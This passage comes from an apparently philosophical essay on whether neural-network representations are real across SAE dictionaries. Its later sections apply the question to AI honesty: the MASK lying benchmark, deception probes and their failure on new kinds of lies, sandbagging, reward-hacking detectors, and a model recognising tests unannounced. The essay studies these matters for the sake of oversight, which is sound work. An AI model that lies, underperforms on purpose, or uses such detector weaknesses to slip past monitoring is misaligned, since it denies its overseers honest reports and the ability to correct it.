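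Researchers also have to decide how much the output may change, how strongly to penalise importance, and whether a mechanism can be more complicated than a single pair of directions. VPD found a small number of active components in transformers, but this isn't evidence that its division is unique. To get such evidence, researchers would have to test the effects of seed and size, as they have for SAEs.

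Even a perfectly stable set of components might not settle Clouseau's case. Suppose that one component supplies the fact about the hotel and another the fact about the train, and that either is enough for the conclusion. The network then gives the same output if either component is removed, but not if both are. The method can meet its requirement equally well by marking either one as important and the other as dispensable, so which one it marks could depend on the random seed. Stich made the same objection to Clark in a different setting. To find out which component Clouseau's network actually used, a researcher would have to look at what each one contributed on that occasion. If both contributed, folk psychology already allows the answer that Clouseau used both.

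## Whether vehicles are real if the decomposition can vary

Researchers can divide the same network into neurons, SAE latents, subspaces or weight components, and the parts from one division don't match the parts from another. A realist about vehicles holds that some division picks out parts that the network has whether or not anyone looks for them. A pragmatist holds that a division can only be better or worse for a purpose. An interpretationist thinks that a system can have beliefs without having a vehicle for each, so on this view, whether a network has beliefs doesn't depend on whether the realist or the pragmatist is right.

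### Shea's four conditions

A realist needs a rule for deciding when two states of a network belong to the same type of vehicle. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, gave four conditions for such a rule. It should:

1. capture part of the mechanism by which the network performs its task;
2. abstract from individual weights and particular patterns of activation;
3. be able to apply to different networks trained on the same task;
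4. help to explain why the network also performs correctly on inputs outside its training set.

Shea's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), points out that a full list of a network's weights is enough to predict everything the network will do. But networks that learn the same task from different starting points usually end up with very different weights, so the list can't explain what they have in common. The fourth condition is a reply to sceptics who think that networks merely fit their training examples.

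Shea proposed clusters of nearby activations as vehicles, such as NETtalk's clusters for vowels and consonants. Shea rejected single neurons because their contents tend to be long disjunctions that rarely recur in other networks, though the recent evidence of specialised neurons weakens that objection. In language models, an activation falls into one cluster or several nested ones, so clusters don't separate the many unrelated features that a model may represent at once.

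A neuron easily meets the condition about mechanism, since the network computes its value and passes it on. Showing that a latent meets it takes an experiment, because an SAE learns its dictionary without any information about later layers. The latent for "short" passes, because setting it to zero changed the model's answer about the word's first letter. Mistral's circle of days also passes, because moving an activation around the circle changed the model's answers. The evidence is weaker for the large subspace that GPT-2's unstable latents occupy. It recurs from run to run, but GPT-2 may not use it as a unit.

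All these candidates can be defined independently of particular activations, since each can be active on many inputs. Defining them independently of the weights is harder, because "neuron 512 in layer 28" means nothing in another network, and neither does a direction written as a list of numbers. Researchers therefore have to describe the candidate by its role, for example as whatever detects Texas and promotes Austin. The type of vehicle is then the role, and a neuron or latent fills that role in one network.

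The reappearance rates of 30% and 75% don't test the third condition, because the studies of seeds compared different dictionaries for one network and the condition concerns different networks. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) presents a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that does bear on it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a broad class of networks trained to recognise objects recover the variables that generated their inputs, up to a linear transformation. Two such networks would each have a direction for the same variable, but their neurons needn't correspond. This favours directions and subspaces over neurons as vehicles, at least for networks of that kind.

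According to Shea, a network succeeds on new inputs because it performs the same operations on them as on its training examples, and because the new inputs share the property that made those operations correct before. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters fits this explanation well, because comparing the current count with the line width can work for widths that were rare in training. A single latent on the curve explains much less, since it covers only one range of counts. Single neurons also tend to explain little, and Llama's circuit for subject-verb agreement needed about 200 of them.

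The conditions exclude many latents, but they don't always determine which of two rival rules to use. They require a rule to capture *some* property of the mechanism, and two rules might capture different properties equally well. A realist who relies on the conditions could end up with several sets of real vehicles for the same layer.

### Re-identification and coarse-graining

Mace adapts Shea's conditions for neuroscience but denies that meeting them establishes realism. The argument starts from how scientists decide that something is real. They try to find it again at other times, with other instruments and in other laboratories, because an error or a quirk of one instrument is unlikely to recur in all of them.

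To find a vehicle again, researchers must judge that two patterns of activity are the same pattern. Connections between neurons vary greatly between brains, and even within one brain from moment to moment, so researchers can't expect an exact match and must ignore some of the differences, for example by smoothing a train of spikes or averaging over a group of animals. Mace calls this coarse-graining. It makes patterns comparable, but it can merge distinct vehicles or discard details that the brain relies on. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is justified as scientific practice, since a population of cells can be worth studying if activating it produces a behaviour. But finding the coarse-grained pattern again doesn't establish that the brain uses it to represent anything.

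Mace argues that building an instrument to detect only real vehicles would not avoid this problem, because nobody could check the instrument without already knowing which vehicles are real. SAE researchers can partly answer this objection by testing their method on artificial data whose true directions they chose. But success on such data supports the method's results on a language model only if the model's activations are also sparse sums of fixed directions, which is part of what is in dispute.

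Matching latents is also a form of coarse-graining. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would lower the reappearance rate for the same dictionaries.

Mace's later essay *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* calls the two problems from the opening section "vehicle indefinity" (blurred boundaries) and "vehicle disjunctivism" (rival candidates). The rival candidates for the vehicle of a memory, for example, might be a group of neurons, a set of synapses or certain molecules. Coarse-graining offers a way around blurred boundaries, but it doesn't settle which candidate is the vehicle.

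The disagreement between dictionaries seems to involve both boundaries and rivals. Choosing a matching threshold is a boundary problem, but no threshold can determine whether a red square has one latent or two, which is a problem of rivals. The experiments on Pythia-70M suggest that boundaries are a minor problem for latents that recur, because each usually had one clear counterpart. GPT-2's unstable latents look more like rivals, since different runs divide much the same region in different ways.

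### What exact interventions can settle

Mace argues that experiments on brains can't isolate a vehicle, because researchers can't change one thing while holding everything else steady. In an artificial network, they can record every activation, change one number, and run the same input again with the same weights. They therefore know what the experiment changed, and the vehicle can't drift between tests.

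But researchers still have to decide which change counts as removing a vehicle. Suppose a layer stores red as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), and a vivid red square produces the activation (2, 1). One dictionary contains the red and square directions. Another contains the red direction and a "red square" direction, (0.71, 0.71).

| Dictionary | Code for (2, 1) | Activation after removing "red" |
|---|---|---|
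| "red" and "square" | 2 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| "red" and "red square" | 1 and 1.41 | (1, 1) |

Both interventions are exact and remove the latent for red, but they are different experiments. The results can't directly refute either dictionary, because each can describe any change to the two numbers, but they can show that one dictionary describes the network's responses more simply. If one later neuron depends only on the first number and another only on the second, the dictionary with "red" and "square" gives the simpler description.

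Exact interventions answer much of Mace's argument, because Mace treats vehicle indeterminacy as a gap in our knowledge, and researchers can close that gap as far as they like in a network. In the remaining cases, two ways of dividing the network into vehicles explain everything it does equally simply. These cases are harder for the realist than any of Mace's examples, because the realist can no longer attribute the conflict to ignorance.

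### Whether vehicles depend on content

Frances Egan combines realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. She holds that the physical structures and the computations they perform are real, while a content such as "edge" is a gloss that scientists add to connect the computation to the world. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call this combination unstable. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with a stimulus or a behaviour, provisionally assign a content to it, then revise the content and the vehicle together. Mace and Roskies argue that if nobody can find the vehicle without the content, Egan can't treat the vehicle as real and the content as a gloss.

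Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that a stimulus helps to determine a content but is not itself a content. Likewise, an assumption that helps scientists discover a structure needn't be an essential property of it. SAEs give Egan some support, because they produce candidate vehicles before anyone has assigned them contents. But they still rely on an assumption, the preference for sparse codes, which plays the role that the choice of stimulus plays in neuroscience. A different preference can yield different candidates. Shea's thesis, that theories of a network's vehicles and of their contents have to develop together, falls between the two sides.

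### Dictionaries as temperature scales

Another response is to accept that several divisions are correct and count as real only what they share. Donald Davidson suggested this for beliefs and meanings. He compared two equally good schemes for interpreting a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The same air can be at 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other, and nobody infers that temperature is unreal. Davidson equates what is invariant with the "facts of the matter" in a remark that George (2004) quotes in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*.

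Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so the doubling depends on the scale. The gaps between successive temperatures are equal on both scales, so their equality is a fact about temperature.

Under this approach, GPT-2's stable latents would count as real relative to the kind of dictionary in which they recur. The unstable latents would not count individually, but the subspace they share would. A count of parts would not be real if it varied between good dictionaries. For example, the two exact descriptions of a red square share the activation and its effects on later layers, but differ in the number of parts.

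What good dictionaries have in common depends on which ones count as good. If every dictionary that reconstructs the activations counts, they may share little beyond the activations themselves. They share much more if only dictionaries of one size and design count, but researchers chose that size and design. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations of a network are equivalent. It considers a network's behaviour on a task, defined as a chosen set of inputs, so choosing different inputs could change which interpretations qualify.

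The measure of agreement should also be invariant to changes that leave the network's behavior the same. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites work by Roeder and colleagues showing that training may determine a representation only up to an invertible linear transformation. If an engineer replaces every activation (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + *y*, *y*) and changes the next layer's weights to undo this, the network behaves exactly as before. The direction for red is still (1, 0), but the direction for square has changed from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so their similarity has risen from 0 to 0.71. Under the usual threshold, they would count as the same latent. The activation for a red square is now (2, 1), which is still one unit of each direction. The combination of features that produces an activation is therefore a better candidate for an invariant than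 the angle between their directions.

A more important difference between dictionaries and temperature scales is that a formula converts every Celsius reading exactly into Fahrenheit, whereas two real SAEs leave out different parts of an activation. The model may therefore predict different words depending on which SAE's reconstruction researchers put back into it. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) similarly contrasts physical instruments, which follow a rule that someone specified, with trained models, which can learn many different rules that satisfy the training objective equally well yet disagree systematically in some contexts.

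Dennett (1991) makes a related objection to Davidson's analogy in *Real Patterns*. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret the same person, Ella. Both can predict most of what she does, but they treat different parts of her behaviour as noise and sometimes make different predictions. Brown may wrongly expect her to order the steak, and Jones will be wrong on another occasion. Neither does better over the long run, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact would show which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. SAEs with different errors are more like Brown and Jones than like two thermometers. What they agree on may still be real, but they differ in more than notation.

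### Choosing the shortest description

Dennett uses data compression to test whether a pattern is real. He considers pictures made of 900 black and white dots, each picture containing the same five black bars with a different amount of random noise. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the full list.

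The length of the description depends on how the exceptions are encoded. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, there are 225 exceptions, and giving the position of each takes about ten bits. That comes to about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to list every dot. A code that uses fewer bits for dots that fit the pattern than for dots that don't needs only about 730, plus a few to describe the bars. Dennett requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anyone can find it, so an inefficient code wouldn't make the bars unreal.

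This test can count many patterns as real at once. Jones might use a simple pattern and tolerate more noise than Brown, who uses a complicated one. McAllister (2026) argues in *Is any pattern nonreal?* that data can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and that neither Dennett's test nor later refinements can separate the real patterns from the rest. Sea level, for example, has a global pattern due to the Earth's rotation, another due to variations in gravity, and smaller ones due to tides and currents. Each looks like noise to someone studying a different one. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

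An SAE also splits an activation into a pattern and a remainder, so McAllister's conclusion would make counting vehicles pointless. But McAllister assumes that researchers know the world's structures only through patterns in data. Researchers studying a network also have the weights of every later layer, so they can check whether a pattern affects what those layers compute.

One could get a single answer from Dennett's idea by counting only the shortest description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed something like this for SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), with description length replacing sparsity. On images of handwritten digits, they found that latents for substantial line segments did better than those for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

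An example from Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, shows how the choice would work. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with too many latents might learn the nine combinations instead of the six attributes. Suppose that every feature has full strength when present, that all nine combinations are equally common, and that each direction costs the same number of bits to write down. Naming one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Naming a colour and then a shape takes 2 × log₂ 3, which is also 3.17 bits. The codes cost the same, so the size of the dictionary decides:

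| What occurs in the data | Attribute directions | Combination directions | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours, three shapes, every combination | 6 | 9 | Attributes |
| Three colours, each with its own shape | 6 | 3 | Combinations |
| Two colours, two shapes, every combination | 4 | 4 | Tie |

This improves on the L1 penalty, which favours combinations in the first case too if the dictionary has room for them. But the shortest description of the activations needn't match how the network uses them. If each colour always occurs with its own shape, later layers might still read colour and shape separately. A better criterion would measure the length of a description of both the activations and the later layers' responses to them.

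Dictionaries are also likely to tie on description length when they disagree. Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce dictionaries with the same number of latents and the same number active at a time, so if their errors are about the same size, their description lengths are too. Equally good tilings of an evenly filled circle tie for the same reason. Description length can therefore help to choose between dictionaries of different sizes, but it will rarely help when they differ only in seed.

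### Smith's doubts about a complete catalogue

Smith doubts that any list of directions would include all of a network's vehicles. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all of their features this way. Finding more directions supports the weak hypothesis but provides little evidence for the strong one.

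Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Combined with the strong hypothesis, this implies that a large enough catalogue of latents would completely describe the model. Smith describes a direction that counts how many times a repeated step has run. Such a direction could be essential to a computation but correspond to nothing in the input or output, so a label based on the text that activates it would not describe its role.

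Smith's more serious doubt concerns tacit representation, an idea taken from Dennett. A network could follow the rule for how a knight moves in chess because many small circuits together produce legal moves, even though no state represents the rule. Smith also considers AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The program may prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, without representing its reasons anywhere. Smith accepts that it must represent the result of the search, but the reasons are spread over the whole process. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights, and uses the example only to show that tacit reasons are possible.

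In a 2024 comment on the essay, Smith added that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that sufficiently large SAEs will converge on one set of features, but knew of no evidence that they do. Peng and colleagues later found some evidence in embedding models, where many features persisted as dictionaries grew. But an SAE can find only directions, so even perfect convergence would not show whether the network also has tacit knowledge that no dictionary contains.

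### Belief without vehicles

Fodor expects the order we see in people's behaviour to appear more clearly inside the head. Dennett jokes that, if so, a suitable "syntactoscope" would let us read the inner sentences directly. He thinks the order may instead be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which contains it. Beliefs would then be real patterns in what a system is disposed to do, and how real they are would depend on how well they let us predict its behaviour.

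Dennett illustrates this with a second set of dot pictures. He starts with five blurred bands, then repeatedly picks a random column of three dots and gives all three the majority colour. Sharp edges appear, although no step draws a bar. Dennett and Paul Churchland suggest that language has a similar effect on thought, because separate words make a continuous inner state look like a set of definite propositions.

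SAEs could mislead researchers in the same way. A TopK encoder set to 40 gives 40 active latents whether or not the activation has 40 separate parts. A definite list of active latents is therefore poor evidence that the activation itself was divided into distinct parts. Latents that recur across training runs are better evidence, since few recur when SAEs are trained on a network with random weights.

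An interpretationist can ask whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France without first choosing a dictionary. But interpretationism has its own indeterminacy, as the case of Brown and Jones illustrates. It can leave some questions about belief without an answer, just as a tie between dictionaries can.

A realist about vehicles can be an interpretationist about belief. In a discussion of *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea sets beliefs and desires aside because explaining the content of simpler states is hard enough. One could therefore hold that Haiku's curve is a real vehicle for the number of characters in a line, and that Haiku's beliefs, if it has any, are patterns in its behaviour.

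### Discrete tokening under each view

For a realist who adopts Shea's four conditions, discrete tokening holds where a candidate vehicle meets all four and no rival meets them equally well. Haiku's character count is a good case. Its vehicle is a curve and each token is a position on it, which is more continuous than in Fodor's picture but still identifiable. Most latents haven't passed comparable tests, so whether discrete tokening holds for them is an open question.

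A pragmatist can say that a latent for Texas occurred if it is useful to describe the model that way, for instance to someone who wants to steer it. This view can't support Fodor's theory, which requires tokens of a representation to cause other thoughts, because what causes what doesn't depend on a researcher's purpose.

The comparison with temperature scales implies that a state with a given content has occurred if every good dictionary contains such a state, and has not occurred if none does. If only some do, there is no settled answer. Both dictionaries contain something that carries the content "red square", either one latent or a pair of latents, but only one dictionary contains a separate state for "red". The whole thought can therefore have a definite token even if its parts do not, which is a serious problem for Fodor's claim that a complex thought must contain tokens of its simpler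 constituents.

Choosing the decomposition with the shortest description settles which vehicles a network has only when one description is clearly shortest. Under interpretationism, a system can have beliefs without having a separate token for any of them, although it might still have separate tokens for some.

The invariance approach fits the measured disagreement between dictionaries best, provided that researchers also test whether later layers use what the dictionaries share. It treats the stable latents as good candidates for vehicles without assigning a definite number to the unstable ones. It supports discrete tokening for some contents, but not the general claim that every content a network represents has its own state.

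## Honesty criteria that refer to internal states

Researchers usually define an honest AI system as one that asserts only what it believes. If there is sometimes no fact about which belief-like states a network has, there may also be no fact about whether it is being honest. How serious this problem is depends on whether the definition identifies beliefs by a system's internal states or by its answers.

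### Asserting only what one believes

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave an early statement of the definition. They write it as a rule that must hold for every statement S:

states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Honesty differs from truthfulness, which is stating only what is true, and from being undeluded, which is believing only what is true. An honest system will state falsehoods if its beliefs are false, and an undeluded system may still lie.

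The rule needs an account of belief. Evans and colleagues take no strong position on how to ascribe beliefs, but they expect a good method to meet two conditions. The beliefs it ascribes should predict what the system does where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. An interpretationist could check the first condition without looking inside the network. Checking the second requires a way to divide the network's internal states, but two dictionaries might each seem to supply a natural correspondence.

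Evans and colleagues doubted that honesty could be the only standard. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make it so hard to interpret that "belief" barely applied to it. Training might also produce such a system unintentionally, if lying freely earned more reward. It may also be unclear who is speaking. When a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know is false, the company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson has not. Similarly, a network of AI systems could produce a falsehood without any one system contradicting its own beliefs.

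### Belief as an answer given without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) identifies belief by behaviour instead. It defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. A model lies if it contradicts this belief, intending someone to accept the false statement. The team wrote scenarios, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false claim could plausibly mislead people, but didn't check for intent case by case.

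Each of the 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model an incentive to say something false about it. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. A second language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares these answers. People checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time.

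Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. The team also removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its own responses had been lies. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases.

None of this requires any assumption about vehicles. If a model's answers to neutral prompts conflict, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief, so they don't count anything it then states under pressure as a lie. The same statement would break the rule in *Truthful AI*, because a model with no belief about a claim doesn't believe it when asserting it.

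The difference can affect a model's score. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs about 90 of 100 propositions and lies about 45 of them, while another has consistent beliefs about 50 and lies about 25. Each lies half the time when it has a belief, but the first gets an honesty score of 55% and the second gets 75%. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, which could explain part of their lower honesty scores. Ren and colleagues also calculate lie rates using only the propositions about which a model has a consistent belief, which avoids the problem.

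### One activation, two verdicts

A definition of honesty based on internal states can give different verdicts on the same response. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement prevents colds, and the model replies that it does. At one layer the activation is (3, 4), and two dictionaries each reconstruct it exactly.

| Dictionary | Active latent | Direction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "P is false" | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
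| Second | "P is disputed" | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Second | "the user wants reassurance" | (0, 1) | 4 |

After a model asserts P, a researcher using the first dictionary finds a state in the model meaning that P is false, and concludes that the model is lying. A researcher using the second dictionary finds no such state. The model may believe P while recognising that others dispute it, and then its answer is honest, if perhaps too confident. Or it may have no belief about P, in which case its answer breaks the rule in *Truthful AI* but isn't a lie by MASK's standard.

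An active latent labelled "P is false" does not necessarily express a belief. A stricter test of belief would still have to be applied to some internal state, and the candidates differ between dictionaries.

Wrong labels could also explain the conflict. If the first latent is mostly active on text where people reassure each other about doubtful remedies, "P is false" is a bad label, and correcting it would bring the verdicts closer together. If both sets of labels pass further tests, researchers could look at later layers. Finding a component there that responds to the dispute whether or not the user wants reassurance would be evidence for the second dictionary. Without such evidence, a definition that relies on a list of active latents gives no settled verdict.

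### Reading the whole activation

A linear probe avoids this dependence on the dictionary. It multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a fixed weight, adds the results, and flags the response if the total exceeds a threshold. If a dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly, with values *f* and directions *d*, then

*w* · *x* = *f*₁(*w* · *d*₁) + *f*₂(*w* · *d*₂) + …

because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. With weights of (0.5, 0.25), the reading for (3, 4) is 2.5. The first dictionary gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the second gives 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5. If the threshold is 2, the probe flags the response under either description.

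Any function of an activation, linear or not, has the same value however a researcher writes the activation as a sum. At least for a given probe, a criterion stated on activations therefore doesn't depend on which sum the researcher chooses, just as an object's temperature doesn't depend on whether it is reported in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The explanation of the probe's reading can still depend on the dictionary. Under the first dictionary, the whole 2.5 comes from "P is false". Under the second, 1.5 comes from "P is disputed" and 1 from "the user wants reassurance". If a probe is trained on the values of latents, the reading itself can also depend on the dictionary, because training can give each latent any weight, whatever its direction. Real SAEs also leave out part of the activation, so the same probe can give different readings on two SAEs' reconstructions. Researchers can avoid this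 by applying the probe to the activation itself.

The verdict now depends on the probe's training examples. If most of the lies in those examples went to users who wanted reassurance, the probe might learn the weights (0.5, 0.25). If such users mostly received true answers, it might learn (0.5, −0.25), and its reading for the same activation would be 0.5, well below the threshold. Each probe gives the same reading under every exact decomposition, but the two probes give different verdicts on whether the model is lying.

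This dependence is large in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) explains 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data, the layer, or how readings from different tokens are combined. Choosing the best single probe improved performance only slightly, about a third as much as matching probes to particular kinds of deception after the fact.

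### How well deception detectors work

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Deception probes often perform much worse on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

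SAEs might help by separating deception from whatever else is in the activation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2 27B by training the same kinds of probe on the activations and on the values of 131,072 SAE latents. The training examples included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the tests covered four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC for the logistic regression probes. The last column is for a probe trained on part of the same test, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

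| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE latents | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazards | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The latents gave no clear advantage. They contain no information that the activation lacks, so they could help only by making the relevant information easier to use. The last column suggests that most of these lies leave some trace in the network, although a probe trained on part of a test may also learn patterns specific to that test.

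A score of 0.35 is worse than guessing. On another model, Mistral Small, the score for the same kind of lie was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, so the probe nearly always gave the honest response the higher reading. Reversing the readings would make the probe a good detector of these lies, but its user would first have to know which lies require the reversal. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a simple fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of hazardous knowledge. They also acknowledge that differences between the training and test data probably contributed.

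An earlier comparison also favoured ordinary probes. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. Logistic regression was better than SAE probes at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text, but the methods performed about equally well at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

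Choosing latents by their labels seems riskier still. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents with labels about deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It suggests that either the automatic labels were inadequate or the lying depended on computations spread over many latents. By contrast, some patterns of latents distinguished the model's responses on 149 prompts about insider trading. Ma and colleagues activated some latents by inserting only a few words, so a "deception" latent might respond only to words such as "secretly".

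### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer tools describe an activation in sentences instead of a list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team corroborated these findings with other methods.

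Sentences can state who is deceiving whom, which a list of latents leaves open. But the training rewards descriptions for accurate reconstruction, not directly for faithfulness. In the supplement example, "P is false" and "P is disputed and the user wants reassurance" might both let the second copy rebuild (3, 4). A description in words would then depend on the training run, much as a list of latents depends on the dictionary.

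Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Requiring dictionaries to agree

One repair is to count a model as lying only if every good dictionary contains a state that conflicts with its assertion. In the supplement example, we would then withhold the verdict that the model is lying, which seems right if nothing else favours either dictionary.

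If a response is flagged only when every good dictionary contains a conflicting state, the result depends on how many dictionaries the assessor uses. Each additional dictionary can only remove flags, so a developer under assessment would want as many as possible. An assessor more worried about missed lies could flag a response if *any* good dictionary contained a conflicting state, but then each additional dictionary could only add flags.

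The rarest latents match worst between training runs, so a rule that requires every dictionary to agree might also miss a lie about an obscure subject. Even when dictionaries trained with the same loss agree, they can be wrong.

### Defining honesty on a subspace

Another option is to define the honesty criterion on a subspace, so that only the part of the activation in that subspace determines whether the model meets the criterion. This would avoid having to choose among the many sets of directions that span the same subspace.

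Yoo and Skapars provide some evidence that useful subspaces exist. They took the 100 directions along which Llama's activations varied most in the role-playing data, then searched for a small subset that would let a probe trained on those data work on other datasets too. Using only 8 to 15 directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the 0.936 and 0.869 of probes trained on those tests.

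But the search used labelled examples from each new test, so someone already had to know which responses were deceptive. When a language model instead chose 19 directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The best directions also differed between tests, and only five were among the best for more than one of the three tests. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether Llama uses any of these subspaces. Even if it does, a subspace that separates deceptive from honest responses needn't contain the belief the model contradicts when it deceives.

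### Defining honesty by causal effects

A criterion could instead count only states that the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that these can differ from the states a probe reads. They told Gemma-2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, then ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

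Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer in 13 to 27% of cases, depending on the number removed. Removing latents important only to the probe changed it in 6%, and removing random ones in 1%. But the latents important only to the probe had a larger effect on the probe's own reading. On statements that the team hadn't used to rank the latents, the gap in changed answers narrowed to 12% against 9%. A probe can therefore detect a lie partly from latents that have little influence on the answer.

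An intervention can change a model's answers without making the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", and overall accuracy did not improve. The experiment used latents from a single SAE, so what it removed depended on that SAE.

A causal criterion also has to specify which effects matter. A car dealer who would praise any car on the lot is lying when he praises one he believes is bad, even though that belief has no influence on his sales talk. A criterion that counted only the causes of the assertion would miss the belief, so it would also have to consider the belief's other effects, such as what the dealer tells a friend. For a language model, that means checking whether the same state affects its answers and actions in other situations, which requires many experiments for each belief.

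### Dropping internal states

An honesty criterion that doesn't refer to internal states doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary. MASK uses such a criterion, but it has to assume that neutral questions put no pressure on the model. A model that recognises a test may answer differently from how it would in use, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model can recognise a test without saying so. A worse problem is that a behavioural test will count a model as honest if it tells the same lie in every situation. For example, if a model always denies knowing how to do something, the test will record a consistent belief that it doesn't know.

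Lindsey gives a further reason to expect this drawback to grow. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's words may miss more of the reasoning behind its answers.

*Truthful AI* goes further and proposes a standard that doesn't mention belief, under which systems should avoid negligent falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. An assessor can apply this standard to the claim about the supplement by checking the medical evidence. It is harder to apply to a model's claims about its own plans, because outsiders may have no independent way to check them. The standard also treats careless mistakes and deliberate deception alike, so it suits a regulator better than someone trying to find out whether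 a model is deceptive.

### Whether a detector needs an account of vehicles

One could reply that engineers can build a useful detector without settling any of this. A breathalyser works if its readings predict blood alcohol, even if the officer using it has no theory of intoxication. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar attitude in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced a shift from reverse-engineering networks to working directly on practical problems and judging progress by empirical results. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. The probes are efficient enough to run in real time, and they don't require anyone to count the model's beliefs.

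The reply is right about detection. An engineer can measure how often a probe of a model's internal states catches known lies and how often it raises false alarms, and can retrain it when it fails. But this requires a way to identify lies independently of the probe, and the tests that Moustafa and colleagues used identify them by the model's behaviour. A wrong answer to a question about hazards counts as deceptive if it contradicts a belief that the model had established earlier, and a denial of knowing the user's gender counts if the model showed that knowledge in a parallel test.

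A behavioural standard cannot establish whether a probe is right when it flags a model whose answers are consistent everywhere. By that standard the flag is a false alarm, but the model might be a consistent liar, which is the case that an internal criterion was supposed to catch. To get more evidence, researchers could change the state that the probe detects and check whether the model's actions, as well as its answers, change as they would if it had stopped believing that P is false.
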